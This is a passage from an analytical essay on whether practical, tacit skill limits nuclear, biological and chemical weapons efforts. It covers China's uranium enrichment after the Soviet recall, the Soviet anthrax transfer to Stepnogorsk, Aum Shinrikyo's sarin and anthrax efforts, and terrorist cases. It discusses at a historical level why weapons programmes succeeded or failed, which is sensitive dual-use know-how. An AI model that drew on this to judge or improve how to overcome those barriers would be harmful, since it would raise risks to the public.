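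| Plutonium reactor | Excavation and concrete base | Work halted for a time, first plutonium in 1966 |

China's first bomb used enriched uranium, so it did not have to wait for the plutonium reactor. Enrichment was the slowest step. The Lanzhou plant produced its first enriched uranium nearly three and a half years after the Soviet Union recalled its experts, and China tested the bomb nine months later.

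When builders finished the main hall at Lanzhou on 18 December 1959, before the recall, the Soviet specialists said that it was too dirty for the equipment and that cleaning it would take more than a month. The plant's managers put over 1,400 people to work for 24 hours, and the specialists then agreed to let the machines in. The specialists had contributed the judgement that the hall was not yet clean enough, though the official history presents the episode as a triumph of mass effort. Iran's centrifuge technicians later lacked much the same kind of judgement when they handled rotors with bare hands.

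By the summer of 1960, 595 key staff at Lanzhou had a "preliminary understanding" of the technology, but none had run an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union had refused to train Chinese staff at its own enrichment plants, so China had begun building a training laboratory in Beijing in 1958. After the Soviet Union recalled its advisers, the programme relied on this laboratory in their place. Its staff calculated how the plant should behave and tested doubtful steps on a small set of machines before anyone tried them at Lanzhou.

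Surveyors who began work at Lanzhou in January 1961 found 1,395 problems but judged the basic design sound. Workers replaced more than 5,000 valves and fixed more than 10,000 leaks. They started small machines before large ones and single machines before groups, and rehearsed each major test. Meanwhile, a national effort to supply what the Soviet Union had not delivered brought in over 400,000 instruments and parts from 22 cities.

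The managers were wary of changing anything they did not understand. In the spring of 1960, during a national campaign for technical innovation, some workers had removed electrical equipment from the plant to improve it. Mao intervened, advising that a child learning to write must draw block characters before attempting script. Japanese physicists had followed a similar rule when they copied Berkeley's cyclotron, including its makeshift repairs. As the staff came to understand the plant better, they became bolder. Theorists recalculated the start-up order of the machines, which brought the first product half a year ahead of the Soviet plan.

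China closed other gaps much faster. Two research institutes improvised small installations to make the uranium gas and had acceptable material about four months after the recall. They called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse", because a proper factory was still under construction.

Bomb designers in Beijing spent more than a year on repeated calculations and tested explosives on a range borrowed from the army. By the end of 1962 they had a fairly systematic understanding of how the bomb would work, about a year before there was any enriched uranium to put in it. This fits the Nth Country Experiment, in which design on paper was the easier part. Any time the designers lost because they had no Soviet model probably did not delay the test by much, since they had to wait for the uranium anyway.

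Foreign observers expected China to take longer to build a bomb. After the recall, some predicted that it would not have one for 20 years. According to the National Security Archive, American officials thought that the first Chinese device would use plutonium and were startled to find that it contained enriched uranium. They did not believe that Lanzhou had been running long enough to produce it.

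### How much time the withdrawal cost

Shen and Xia conclude that the end of Soviet help may have slowed China considerably. Chinese engineers had not yet mastered key technology and often had to restart projects from the beginning. The agreed schedule partly supports this, since the Lanzhou plant was due to be completed in 1959 or 1960 but produced nothing until 1964. However, the schedule was set in 1958, when work on the plant's main building had only just begun, and large projects often run late even when all their advisers stay.

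In their letter of June 1959, the Soviet leaders gave a more useful forecast, telling the Chinese that they would need at least two more years to produce fissile material. On that estimate the material could have arrived in mid-1961 at the earliest, so the break delayed it by at most about two and a half years. However, the Soviet leaders were trying to persuade the Chinese that holding back the model would do no harm, which gave them a reason to make the wait look long. If they really expected the material sooner, the delay could have been greater.

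Even an exact figure for the delay would not measure the value of the advisers' skill, because the Soviet Union also stopped sending equipment and took back documents in the same months. The nine projects that closed for lack of equipment and materials would have struggled even if every adviser had stayed. The missing components at Lanzhou were also a supply problem, at least until Chinese factories had to learn to make them.

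The recall also came in the middle of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation. The famine killed tens of millions of people. Some workers at Lanzhou thought of going home to farm, and the authorities gave the plant special food supplies to keep it running. Hardship on this scale would have slowed construction with or without Soviet help. But the government responded to the shortages and the recall by concentrating on fewer projects, and Lanzhou was its first priority. The plant may therefore have received more labour and attention after August 1960 than it would have in a calmer period.

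The 1964 test rules out the strong version of the barrier argument for a country in China's position, with most of an enrichment plant and several hundred partly trained staff. It counts less against the weak version. The implications depend on how China managed without its advisers. If Chinese staff had already learned the essential skills by 1960, the case supports the premise that skill moves through personal contact, and the Soviet Union acted too late. One Soviet diplomat in Beijing took roughly this view. He called the refusal to supply a model bomb a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and gave up Moscow's leverage. If Chinese teams rebuilt the skills by trial and error, a large and determined state can do without teachers, though it takes longer.

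The evidence from Lanzhou suggests that Chinese staff learned some of the necessary skill from the Soviet specialists and had to develop the rest themselves. In 1960 they knew the plant's principles and had seen the specialists' standards, but they learned to run it through two years of trials. Dated records for each project could show more clearly how much skill had been passed on before the recall. If a project had all its equipment, starting work soon after the recall would suggest that its staff already had the skill, while a long series of failed trials would suggest that they had to rebuild it. A project that sat idle until a part arrived would provide little evidence about skill.

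Comparing China's progress on uranium and plutonium gives a rough idea of how much the delivered equipment helped. China obtained enriched uranium in 1964 from a plant that was almost fully equipped when the Soviet Union recalled its experts, and plutonium two years later from one that was barely begun. If Chinese engineers learned things at the Lanzhou uranium plant that helped them with the reactor, the gap understates the advantage of having the equipment. But the government also halted work on the reactor to give priority to uranium, which makes the advantage look larger than it was.

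Judgements of the Soviet contribution vary. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed to have saved China at least 15 years, a figure that the essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes. Shen and Xia think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. The standard Western history, *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) by John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives the Soviet Union a critical role at the start but credits the Chinese with most of the work, according to Publishers Weekly's review. These last two views are compatible, because China could have done most of the work and still have needed Soviet help to test a bomb by 1964.

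The hydrogen bomb is a further test, since China built it without foreign help. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Hui Zhang dates the first hydrogen bomb test to 28 December 1966, two years and two months after China's first atomic test. That interval was shorter than in any of the other four early nuclear states. Hecker counts a test in June 1967 as the first. On either date, China had designers by the mid-1960s who could do difficult new work without a teacher, although some of their skill may have begun with Soviet instruction.

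Hecker goes further and argues that the break with Moscow helped China's weapons programme succeed, which would have been unlikely with continued Soviet help. Nie Rongzhen had complained that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind. If the advisers had stayed on those terms, China might have had its first uranium sooner but taken longer to develop designers who could work without them.

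## State biological weapons programmes: the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa

The materials for biological weapons are easier to obtain than those for nuclear weapons, so a biological programme's poor results are more likely to reflect a lack of skill. Most of the bacteria and viruses that governments have tried to turn into weapons occur in nature, and much of the equipment has ordinary uses in medicine and industry.

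Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, argues that practical expertise, and the way governments organised the people who had it, limited state biological weapons programmes more than materials or published information did. She makes this argument in an article, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), and in a 2014 book with the same main title. Her evidence comes from archives and from interviews with people from the former American and Soviet programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. She accepts that biological weapons can be made, since the United States and the Soviet Union both made them. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, praised the book but questioned how it defines success and explains failure. Her reply appears alongside their reviews.

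In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes interviewing a Russian weapons scientist soon after the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. She asked whether a terrorist group could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Skilled people often forget how much they know, which would explain their first answers. But her questions also drew their attention to the difficulties, and they might have answered differently if she had asked about short cuts.

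### Why living agents need local skill

Unlike enriched uranium, which has the same properties everywhere, microbes evolve and react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that even water and equipment vary between sites, so scientists have to adapt a protocol before they can use it somewhere new. The people who wrote the protocol may be unable to warn them about these differences, having never worked under other conditions. Turning a laboratory sample into a weapon also takes several stages, each with its own specialists, and contamination can ruin the work at any stage. Both the American and Soviet programmes had contamination problems that their scientists sometimes could not solve.

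Experience with one microbe is of limited use with another. Biological weapon makers can choose among many bacteria, viruses and toxins, whereas nuclear weapon makers have two main materials to master. On the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that programmes which failed with one agent often switched to another, hoping it would be easier. They then had to start much of their learning again.

Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, found a similar dependence on local skill in civilian research when she studied the New York laboratory that made poliovirus artificially in the early 2000s. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account on Hear This Idea, the work depended on a preparatory task that universities teach as routine, but some members of the laboratory were much better at it than others. A young researcher came from Belgium to learn the task and could do it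 after about a year, but he could not make it work when he went home. The scientists suspected a difference in local materials.

The Belgian researcher had been through the long apprenticeship considered necessary in the barrier argument, so a lack of manual skill does not fully explain his failure. He also needed to know which local conditions mattered, and his teachers could not tell him because they did not know either. The TEA laser builders who gave misleading advice about electrodes were in a similar position to his teachers.

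### The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most detailed example is the Soviet Union's attempt to move an anthrax weapon from one of its sites to another. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) gives the institutional background. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which required it to end all offensive work. A year later it set up Biopreparat, a network of about 40 research and production sites that did some civilian work and served as cover for a weapons programme.

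The Soviet army did its main anthrax work at an institute in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. In 1979 an accidental release of spores there killed about 70 people, and the authorities had to cut back the work. They chose Stepnogorsk, a closed town in northern Kazakhstan, as the replacement site. Construction of the new plant began in 1982, behind a civilian biotechnology factory. Kanatjan Alibekov, who had run another Biopreparat site, became its director at the end of 1983. In his memoir, quoted in Caspian Post's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk*, he recalls an order to turn a "sleepy facility" into a plant that would eventually take over from Sverdlovsk.

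Stepnogorsk received samples and extensive protocols from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon. According to *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, the Stepnogorsk staff could not produce the weapon from these alone and needed five years to succeed. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the design institute came to work alongside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new plant, its staff and the local conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the Russian original.

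The published dates are hard to reconcile. Bozheyeva and colleagues report that core specialists and equipment moved from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and that Alibekov's team developed its anthrax agent in 1988. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that the production process was complete in the early 1980s, but this can hardly be right because construction of the plant only started in 1982. The 1988 date fits her figure of five years well if the five years began with Alibekov's appointment. It also suggests that the five years included the three years of adaptation, since another three years would have lasted until about 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed.

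This is strong evidence that documents and samples were not enough. Stepnogorsk belonged to the same state as the designers, so it did not have to steal anything or work from a partial description, as Khariton's team did with the American bomb. It had modern equipment, recruited some of the best biotechnologists in Russia and sent new staff on specialised courses. Alibekov's deputy had come from another military biological institute, so the leaders were not beginners. If good protocols could replace contact with experienced people, they should have done so at Stepnogorsk.

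However, the five years are a poor measure of how long it took to acquire the missing skill, because the plant was still under construction and hiring staff for part of that time. It employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991. The specialists from Sverdlovsk also brought equipment, so expertise was not the only thing the plant gained from them.

The difference in the final product is also ambiguous. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe the 1988 agent as the deadliest the Soviet Union had. If they are right, some of the experiments may have been meant to improve the weapon rather than reproduce it, much as British designers changed the bomb they had set out to copy.

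In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel reaches much the same conclusion as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley from a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan. She writes that a militarily useful biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". Her agreement adds some support, though the two have collaborated and share a theoretical approach.

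### Smallpox

The Soviet smallpox weapon had a similar history, although Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives fewer details and no dates. One Russian institute designed it and sent samples and protocols to another site for production. The second site could not make the weapon until the designers came to help.

On the podcast she also describes the early years of Vector, a virology institute that Biopreparat created near Novosibirsk in the 1970s. Its director was a well-known smallpox expert, and its staff included very good virologists, but they had never worked on weapons. Weapons scientists at another Russian institute taught them how, which took about five years. She thinks they would have needed much longer on their own.

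The American programme offers a rough comparison, because it began without any experienced weapons scientists to learn from. It recruited from universities such as Harvard, MIT and Cornell, and its veterans said that about two decades passed before they felt they knew their agents well enough to use them in weapons. The comparison makes it plausible that good teachers helped a great deal, but it cannot show by how much. The apparent saving of fifteen years is unreliable because the American programme started some thirty years earlier, with older science, and its veterans were describing when they felt confident rather than when something worked.

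### What the programmes achieved

The book gives the following figures for four state programmes. They are approximate, and the Iraqi sum covers only the last five years.

| Programme | Length | Spending | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Several natural agents in a variety of bombs |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small stock of bombs with about six agents |
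| Iraq | 20 years | More than $80 million | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |

Results were clearly not proportional to spending. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. In its last two decades, the Soviet programme expanded enormously to build weapons from genetically engineered microbes, but produced none. Funding may still explain part of the difference between the large and small programmes. South Africa spent only about $2.5 million a year on average, so even a well-run programme might not have achieved much more.

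Iraq's programme employed about a hundred people. In the roundtable, Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who studies nuclear proliferation, notes that the programme began with a reasonably strong scientific base, which the regime then weakened by replacing professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Many of its staff had trained in the wrong field. One was a cancer specialist, although the programme's agents were a bacterium and a bacterial toxin. The regime also punished failure severely, so staff reported false results, which made it very hard to learn by trial and error.

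South Africa's programme also put loyalty ahead of expertise. At one point, a dentist with no background in biological weapons ran one of its facilities because he was loyal to the programme's director, Wouter Basson. Politicians and generals barely supervised Basson. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Basson used this freedom to enrich himself at the programme's expense, but a South African court acquitted him of fraud in 2002.

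Secrecy made learning harder in all three covert programmes. Managers who fear discovery divide the work and tell each group as little as possible. A scientist with a problem may then not know that someone elsewhere in the programme has already solved it. Soviet officials avoided direct links between institutes, which caused serious trouble when work moved from the laboratory to large-scale production. Managers also favour loyal staff over competent ones because they need people they can trust.

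However, the Manhattan Project succeeded even though it too was secret. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, credits Oppenheimer with keeping its bureaucracy small and bringing its separate parts together. The American biological programme disappointed the armed forces even though it had no treaty violation to hide. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, it was repeatedly reorganised, and political leaders seldom gave it high priority.

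Whether the smaller programmes failed also depends on what counts as a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley means one that can cause mass casualties when used, and by that standard neither Iraq nor South Africa succeeded. Hymans objects that South Africa had mainly wanted poisons for assassinations and got them, and that death squads used them extensively. He also points out that the Sverdlovsk accident might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city, even though the Soviet anthrax weapon was still unfinished by her definition. She replies that an accident is different from using a weapon, and that the agent was still under development. Her distinction is fair for an army, which needs predictable weapons. But the accident shows that a programme could kill many people well before it has a weapon that meets her definition.

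### Missing knowledge or bad management?

Much of this evidence would also fit a simpler explanation, that the programmes were badly run. Hymans presses this point by asking how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if its structure was, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book puts it, "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently". The book points to the country's long history of research in the relevant sciences, but Hymans asks how such a badly managed programme could make use of it.

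He suggests that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation may have helped scientists avoid some of Moscow's interference, whereas those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this, because the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every Soviet facility, and political interference in biology under Stalin had removed many competent scientists. She also cites South Africa, where freedom from interference did not produce good science. In her view, the Soviet programme made progress because some facility directors and politicians managed to overcome its defects, although the divisions between institutes kept their successes from spreading.

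More broadly, she argues that management and tacit knowledge are not really rival explanations, because staff build and keep such knowledge through the way their work is organised. Managers who separate teams, punish mistakes or replace experts with loyalists stop staff learning from one another. A programme can therefore buy the right equipment, hire qualified scientists and still lack the skill it needs.

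This account convincingly explains how bad management can cause a lack of skill, but it makes the argument harder to test. If every management failure also counts as a failure of knowledge, almost any unsuccessful programme will seem to confirm the argument. Montgomery asked for a table comparing all the cases on each of her factors, as a first step towards finding out which were necessary. She replied that the factors interact so closely that a table might oversimplify them. With so many factors and five cases in the book, including the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, no comparison could separate their effects cleanly.

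The three cases differ in whether an experienced adviser would have solved the problem. At Stepnogorsk, the visitors seem to have solved it, at least in part, since the plant answered to the same leadership in Moscow before and after they came. In South Africa, an adviser could have done little about a director who was diverting the programme's resources, if that is what happened. Iraq falls somewhere in between, because its staff lacked relevant experience and could have learned from an expert, but might not have dared to tell him when something went wrong. The Soviet transfers are therefore better evidence for a tacit knowledge barrier than the Iraqi or South African programme.

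Vogel had already argued in *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) that existing versions of the idea of tacit knowledge are not sufficient for assessing threats or designing specific policies. American policy after the Soviet collapse shows why a more detailed version is needed. The United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, so that they would not take their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this was sensible, but after studying how the institutes worked, she concluded that it suited only those where most of the expertise belonged to individuals rather than teams. Where it belonged to teams, the payments kept the members together, often working on the same microbes as before, and so could preserve a collective skill that would have faded if they had separated.

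## Terrorist attempts at biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

The need for tacit knowledge should hinder terrorist groups most. A state can send students abroad or, like China, bring in foreign advisers, but a group planning mass murder has to find experts among its own members or recruit them in secret. Only a few groups are known to have seriously attempted to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The best documented is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995.

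### Aum Shinrikyo's people and money

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Tucker, a former American arms control official, gives a worldwide membership of about 50,000 and assets of more than $1 billion. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Asahara had been teaching his followers to survive a coming apocalypse, and after the defeat he set out to start one.

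Most of what is known about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. From 2008, the team interviewed senior members in prison, some of them on death row, and exchanged letters with others. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these people closely about biological weapons, because the chemical weapons were the ones that had killed people. However, the interviews took place well over a decade after the events. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, did not talk to the team and was executed in 2018, so his reasons for many decisions will probably remain unknown.

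According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Aum's biological weapons effort lasted six years and cost about $10 million. That is about $1.7 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the yearly average for South Africa's state programme. Aum also paid for chemical weapons.

### Why the biological effort failed

Aum worked seriously on two agents, botulinum toxin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In early 1990 its members drove trucks around Tokyo and the surrounding region, spraying what they believed to be the toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Danzig's team estimated that they had brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid. The police did not notice the spraying. Aum turned to anthrax in 1992, released it several times in 1993, and went back to the toxin later that year. None of the attacks with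 either agent is known to have harmed anyone.

Endo's training did not match the task. He had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology, but both of Aum's biological agents come from bacteria. Danzig said at the study's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Iraq had made a similar mistake when it assigned a cancer specialist to work on bacterial weapons.

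Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that Aum never had a microbe capable of serious harm. Some members knew that their anthrax strain was harmless and hoped to make it dangerous themselves, but he thinks this was almost certainly beyond their ability. The lack of a dangerous microbe is hard to separate from the lack of skill, since an experienced bacteriologist might have told them early on that they were wasting their time.

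Secrecy contributed to both problems. Aum avoided ordinary scientific suppliers because it feared the police could trace a purchase after an attack. Danzig and colleagues also found that secrecy kept out second opinions, and that Asahara gave the work to members he trusted, who had little practical experience. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites Aum as an example of how covert work stops knowledge from spreading within a programme.

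Haste and poor leadership made it harder for Aum's members to learn from their mistakes. Asahara made sudden demands, and senior members exaggerated their progress to please him. Aum sprayed the toxin despite good evidence that it did not work, which even a beginner could have understood. Mice that received it stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning.

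Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that cults may be the organisations least suited to developing such weapons, because a paranoid atmosphere full of fantasy discourages sound scientific judgement. Aum's members, for example, visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes, and the sect bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium for nuclear weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* similarly blames fantastical thinking and capricious leadership for the sect's engineering failures.

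Bleek calls the failure of Aum's biological weapons program overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Even if Aum had obtained a dangerous microbe, it would have struggled to grow and spread it, and would very likely have infected its own members. The case is therefore poor evidence that any single shortage stopped Aum. But overcoming many of these later obstacles would have taken practical skill, so money and materials alone would probably not have been enough.

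### Why the chemical effort did better

Aum first killed people with sarin in 1994, in Matsumoto. The targets were judges in a case involving the sect. They survived, but the wind shifted and people in a nearby apartment building died. Fox News reports eight deaths in Matsumoto and 13 in the subway attack, which injured thousands more. CNAS reports 20 deaths in total for the two attacks.

The two efforts are useful to compare because the same organisation ran both. Both were secret and led by Asahara, who was impatient with both. These shared conditions may explain why both efforts went badly, but they cannot easily explain why only one of them killed people. Differences in the people, the materials and the science itself are a more likely explanation.

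Aum's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry, so his training suited his task much better than Endo's did. The sect could also buy suitable equipment and materials on the open market. Danzig thought the science mattered too. With chemical weapons, he said, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", whereas bacteria need practised handling. His condition about training suggests that chemistry also depends on tacit practical skill, but that this skill is not scarce, because universities teach enough of it to thousands of people who have no interest in weapons.

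With only one biologist and one chemist to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the science or to Aum's choice of staff. An experienced bacteriologist might have got much further than Endo, and a chemist with the wrong background might have failed.

Even the chemical effort succeeded only in part. About 100 Aum members built and ran a plant meant to produce sarin in large quantities, but according to Danzig and colleagues all of Aum's sarin came from the laboratory. A capable individual could make a small amount, but the group never managed to produce it on a large scale. The Soviet and British bomb programmes had also found it much harder to manufacture a weapon than to understand it.

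The police slowed Aum down several times, mostly without meaning to. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on the site. Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. In March 1995 Asahara brought the subway attack forward because he expected another raid. The attack might have been worse if Aum had had more time to prepare. CNAS nevertheless describes the police pursuit as "remarkably lax" overall.

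The study's rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, is that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The ranking is more useful than the figures, since Aum was much slower. It was already building a chemical plant in 1990 and did not kill anyone with sarin until 1994, though it had stopped work for part of that time.

### Al-Qaeda

Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Al-Qaeda took the warnings seriously. In an April 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his organisation had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

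Zawahiri recruited at least two people with scientific training. Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani microbiologist, looked for supplies in Europe. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian who had studied biology at a university in California, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax bacteria in a laboratory he had helped set up near Kandahar airport. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan ended the project that autumn, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December.

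There is no public evidence that Sufaat made a usable weapon. But he had only months, whereas experienced virologists at the Soviet institute Vector needed about five years, even with weapons scientists to teach them. In 2005 a presidential commission on American intelligence concluded that al-Qaeda's biological work had been further advanced than analysts believed before the invasion of Afghanistan. Nobody can tell whether a lack of skill would eventually have stopped that work.

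Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort never got as far as a laboratory. A defector told an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, but he did not know whether the material was genuine. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden and Zawahiri met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. One of them, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had worked on uranium enrichment and reactors but was not a weapon designer. George Tenet, the director of the CIA at the time, later wrote that Mahmood told the al-Qaeda leaders the hardest part would be getting the fissile material. The group never got it, so its failure is little evidence of whether it had the skill to build a weapon.

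### Islamic State

Islamic State had an advantage over Aum and al-Qaeda because it governed a large territory from 2014. It held Mosul, including the university and its laboratories, and did not need to hide from local police. It could also recruit Iraqis who had worked on weapons for Saddam Hussein's government. One of them, an engineer known as Abu Malik, had worked at Iraq's main chemical weapons site before 2003.

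The group used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and made its own sulphur mustard, a blistering agent that armies first used in the First World War. International investigators held it responsible for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Its chemical attacks injured many people but killed few, far fewer than its guns and conventional bombs.

An air strike killed Abu Malik in January 2015. American special forces captured another specialist, Sleiman Daoud al-Afari, early the next year and used what he told them to choose targets for further strikes. The group lost Mosul in 2017, and its known chemical attacks stopped around the same time.

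These recruits suggest that experienced people can carry useful skills from a state programme to a terrorist group, which the American payments to former Soviet scientists were meant to prevent. However, Iraq had made nerve agents as well as mustard, while Islamic State is not known to have made nerve agents. This may be because the few recruits had only part of the Iraqi programme's collective skill, though air strikes and shortages of materials could also explain it.

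### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The sender killed people with a biological weapon within a few weeks, which Aum had failed to do in six years with a large staff.

When the FBI closed the case in 2010, it concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than twenty years. If the FBI was right, one man with that experience succeeded where Aum, a rich organisation without it, had failed.

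Besides his experience, he had a job that gave him dangerous bacteria, a well-equipped laboratory and a legitimate reason to use them, so he did not have to solve the problems of supply and secrecy that troubled Aum. The case shows that an insider can be dangerous, but not how much he could have achieved with the same skill in a rented house, or how much Endo could have achieved with access to Fort Detrick.

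The attribution is also open to doubt. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Some of his colleagues did not believe he could have prepared them unnoticed. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, including Ivins's late hours in the laboratory. It had earlier focused on another scientist, whom it later cleared.

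The attribution is also partly circular as evidence for the barrier argument. Investigators looked among government scientists partly because they thought the letters required expert skill and access to a specialised laboratory, so their conclusion that such a scientist was responsible is not independent proof that the attack needed one.

### The Norwegian attacker of 2011

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik set off a van bomb in the government district of Oslo, killing eight people, and then killed 69 more in a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had no training in chemistry. By his own account, he made the explosives alone on a rented farm in less than three months, working from documents he had found online. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) describes this work as complex chemical synthesis and uses it to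 argue that others give too much weight to tacit knowledge.

Breivik's case is a counterexample to the idea that a beginner needs personal contact with an expert. His diary may exaggerate his persistence and ingenuity, but the bomb went off. He seems to have made up for the lack of a teacher by patiently repeating steps that had gone wrong and comparing different sources. Iran's centrifuge engineers had also worked out what nobody told them, though they had training and the support of a state.

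It is less clear how far the lesson extends to biological weapons. A maker of explosives can often tell soon after a step that it has failed, whereas Aum brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid without establishing that any of it was poisonous. In the manifesto he distributed on the day of his attacks, Breivik recommended biological weapons, particularly anthrax, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium or could have used it. He may have judged biology too difficult, or he may have preferred a bomb and a gun.

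He is also an unusual case, because many would-be bombers give up, injure themselves or attract police attention, and few leave a detailed diary. His success shows that a patient person can learn difficult chemistry from documents, but it does not show how often such people succeed.

### Does the small number of successes show that skill is the barrier?

| Effort | Relevant training | Result |
|---|---|---|
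| Aum, biological | A virologist, working with bacteria | No known casualties |
| Aum, chemical | An organic chemist | 20 or 21 deaths |
| Al-Qaeda, biological | A microbiologist and a biology graduate | No known weapon before the invasion |
| Islamic State, chemical | Veterans of Iraq's state programmes | Crude weapons, few deaths |
| Anthrax letters | An anthrax specialist, if the FBI was right | Five deaths |
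| Norway, explosives | None | Eight deaths from the bomb |

The cases in the table are weak evidence for the barrier argument. Apart from the Norwegian bomber, everyone who killed people had training or experience close to the task. But there are few cases, they differ in many other ways, and two of them rely heavily on disputed or incomplete evidence.

The number of attempts is especially small for biological weapons. Rosenau, writing just before the anthrax letters, counted only Aum as having tried to kill on a large scale with a biological agent. Ten years later Bleek counted two known non-state attempts to make and release airborne biological weapons or anthrax, Aum's and the letters, one of which killed people. If these were independent attempts of equal difficulty, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success would run from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. The count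 is therefore compatible with biological terrorism being either very hard or quite easy for those who try it, and showing that it is hard requires the details of the cases. The evidence from state programmes also comes from small and selective samples.

It is also unclear why attempts are rare. Most terrorist groups use guns and conventional bombs, which are reliable and easy to obtain. Some may have considered biological weapons and rejected them as too difficult, in which case the barrier deterred them without leaving a failed programme to study. Others may never have wanted them, because killing indiscriminately would alienate their supporters or because a bomb was enough. Public evidence seldom shows which reason applied. Zawahiri's memo suggests that a group's belief about the difficulty can matter as much as the difficulty itself.

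Interrupted efforts provide little evidence for or against tacit knowledge as a barrier. The laboratory near Kandahar had produced no known weapon when the invasion cut its work short, but it would be wrong to attribute this to a lack of skill.

A lack of skill can also make interruption more likely, and the evidence for this is better. Fox News quotes Danzig and colleagues as writing that "terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". A group without experienced members needs more trials, and each trial gives neighbours, suppliers and the police another chance to notice. This weak version of the argument depends on someone acting on the warning. In 1993 people living near an Aum building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell while the sect was releasing its anthrax from the roof. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

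## Copying captured or purchased hardware

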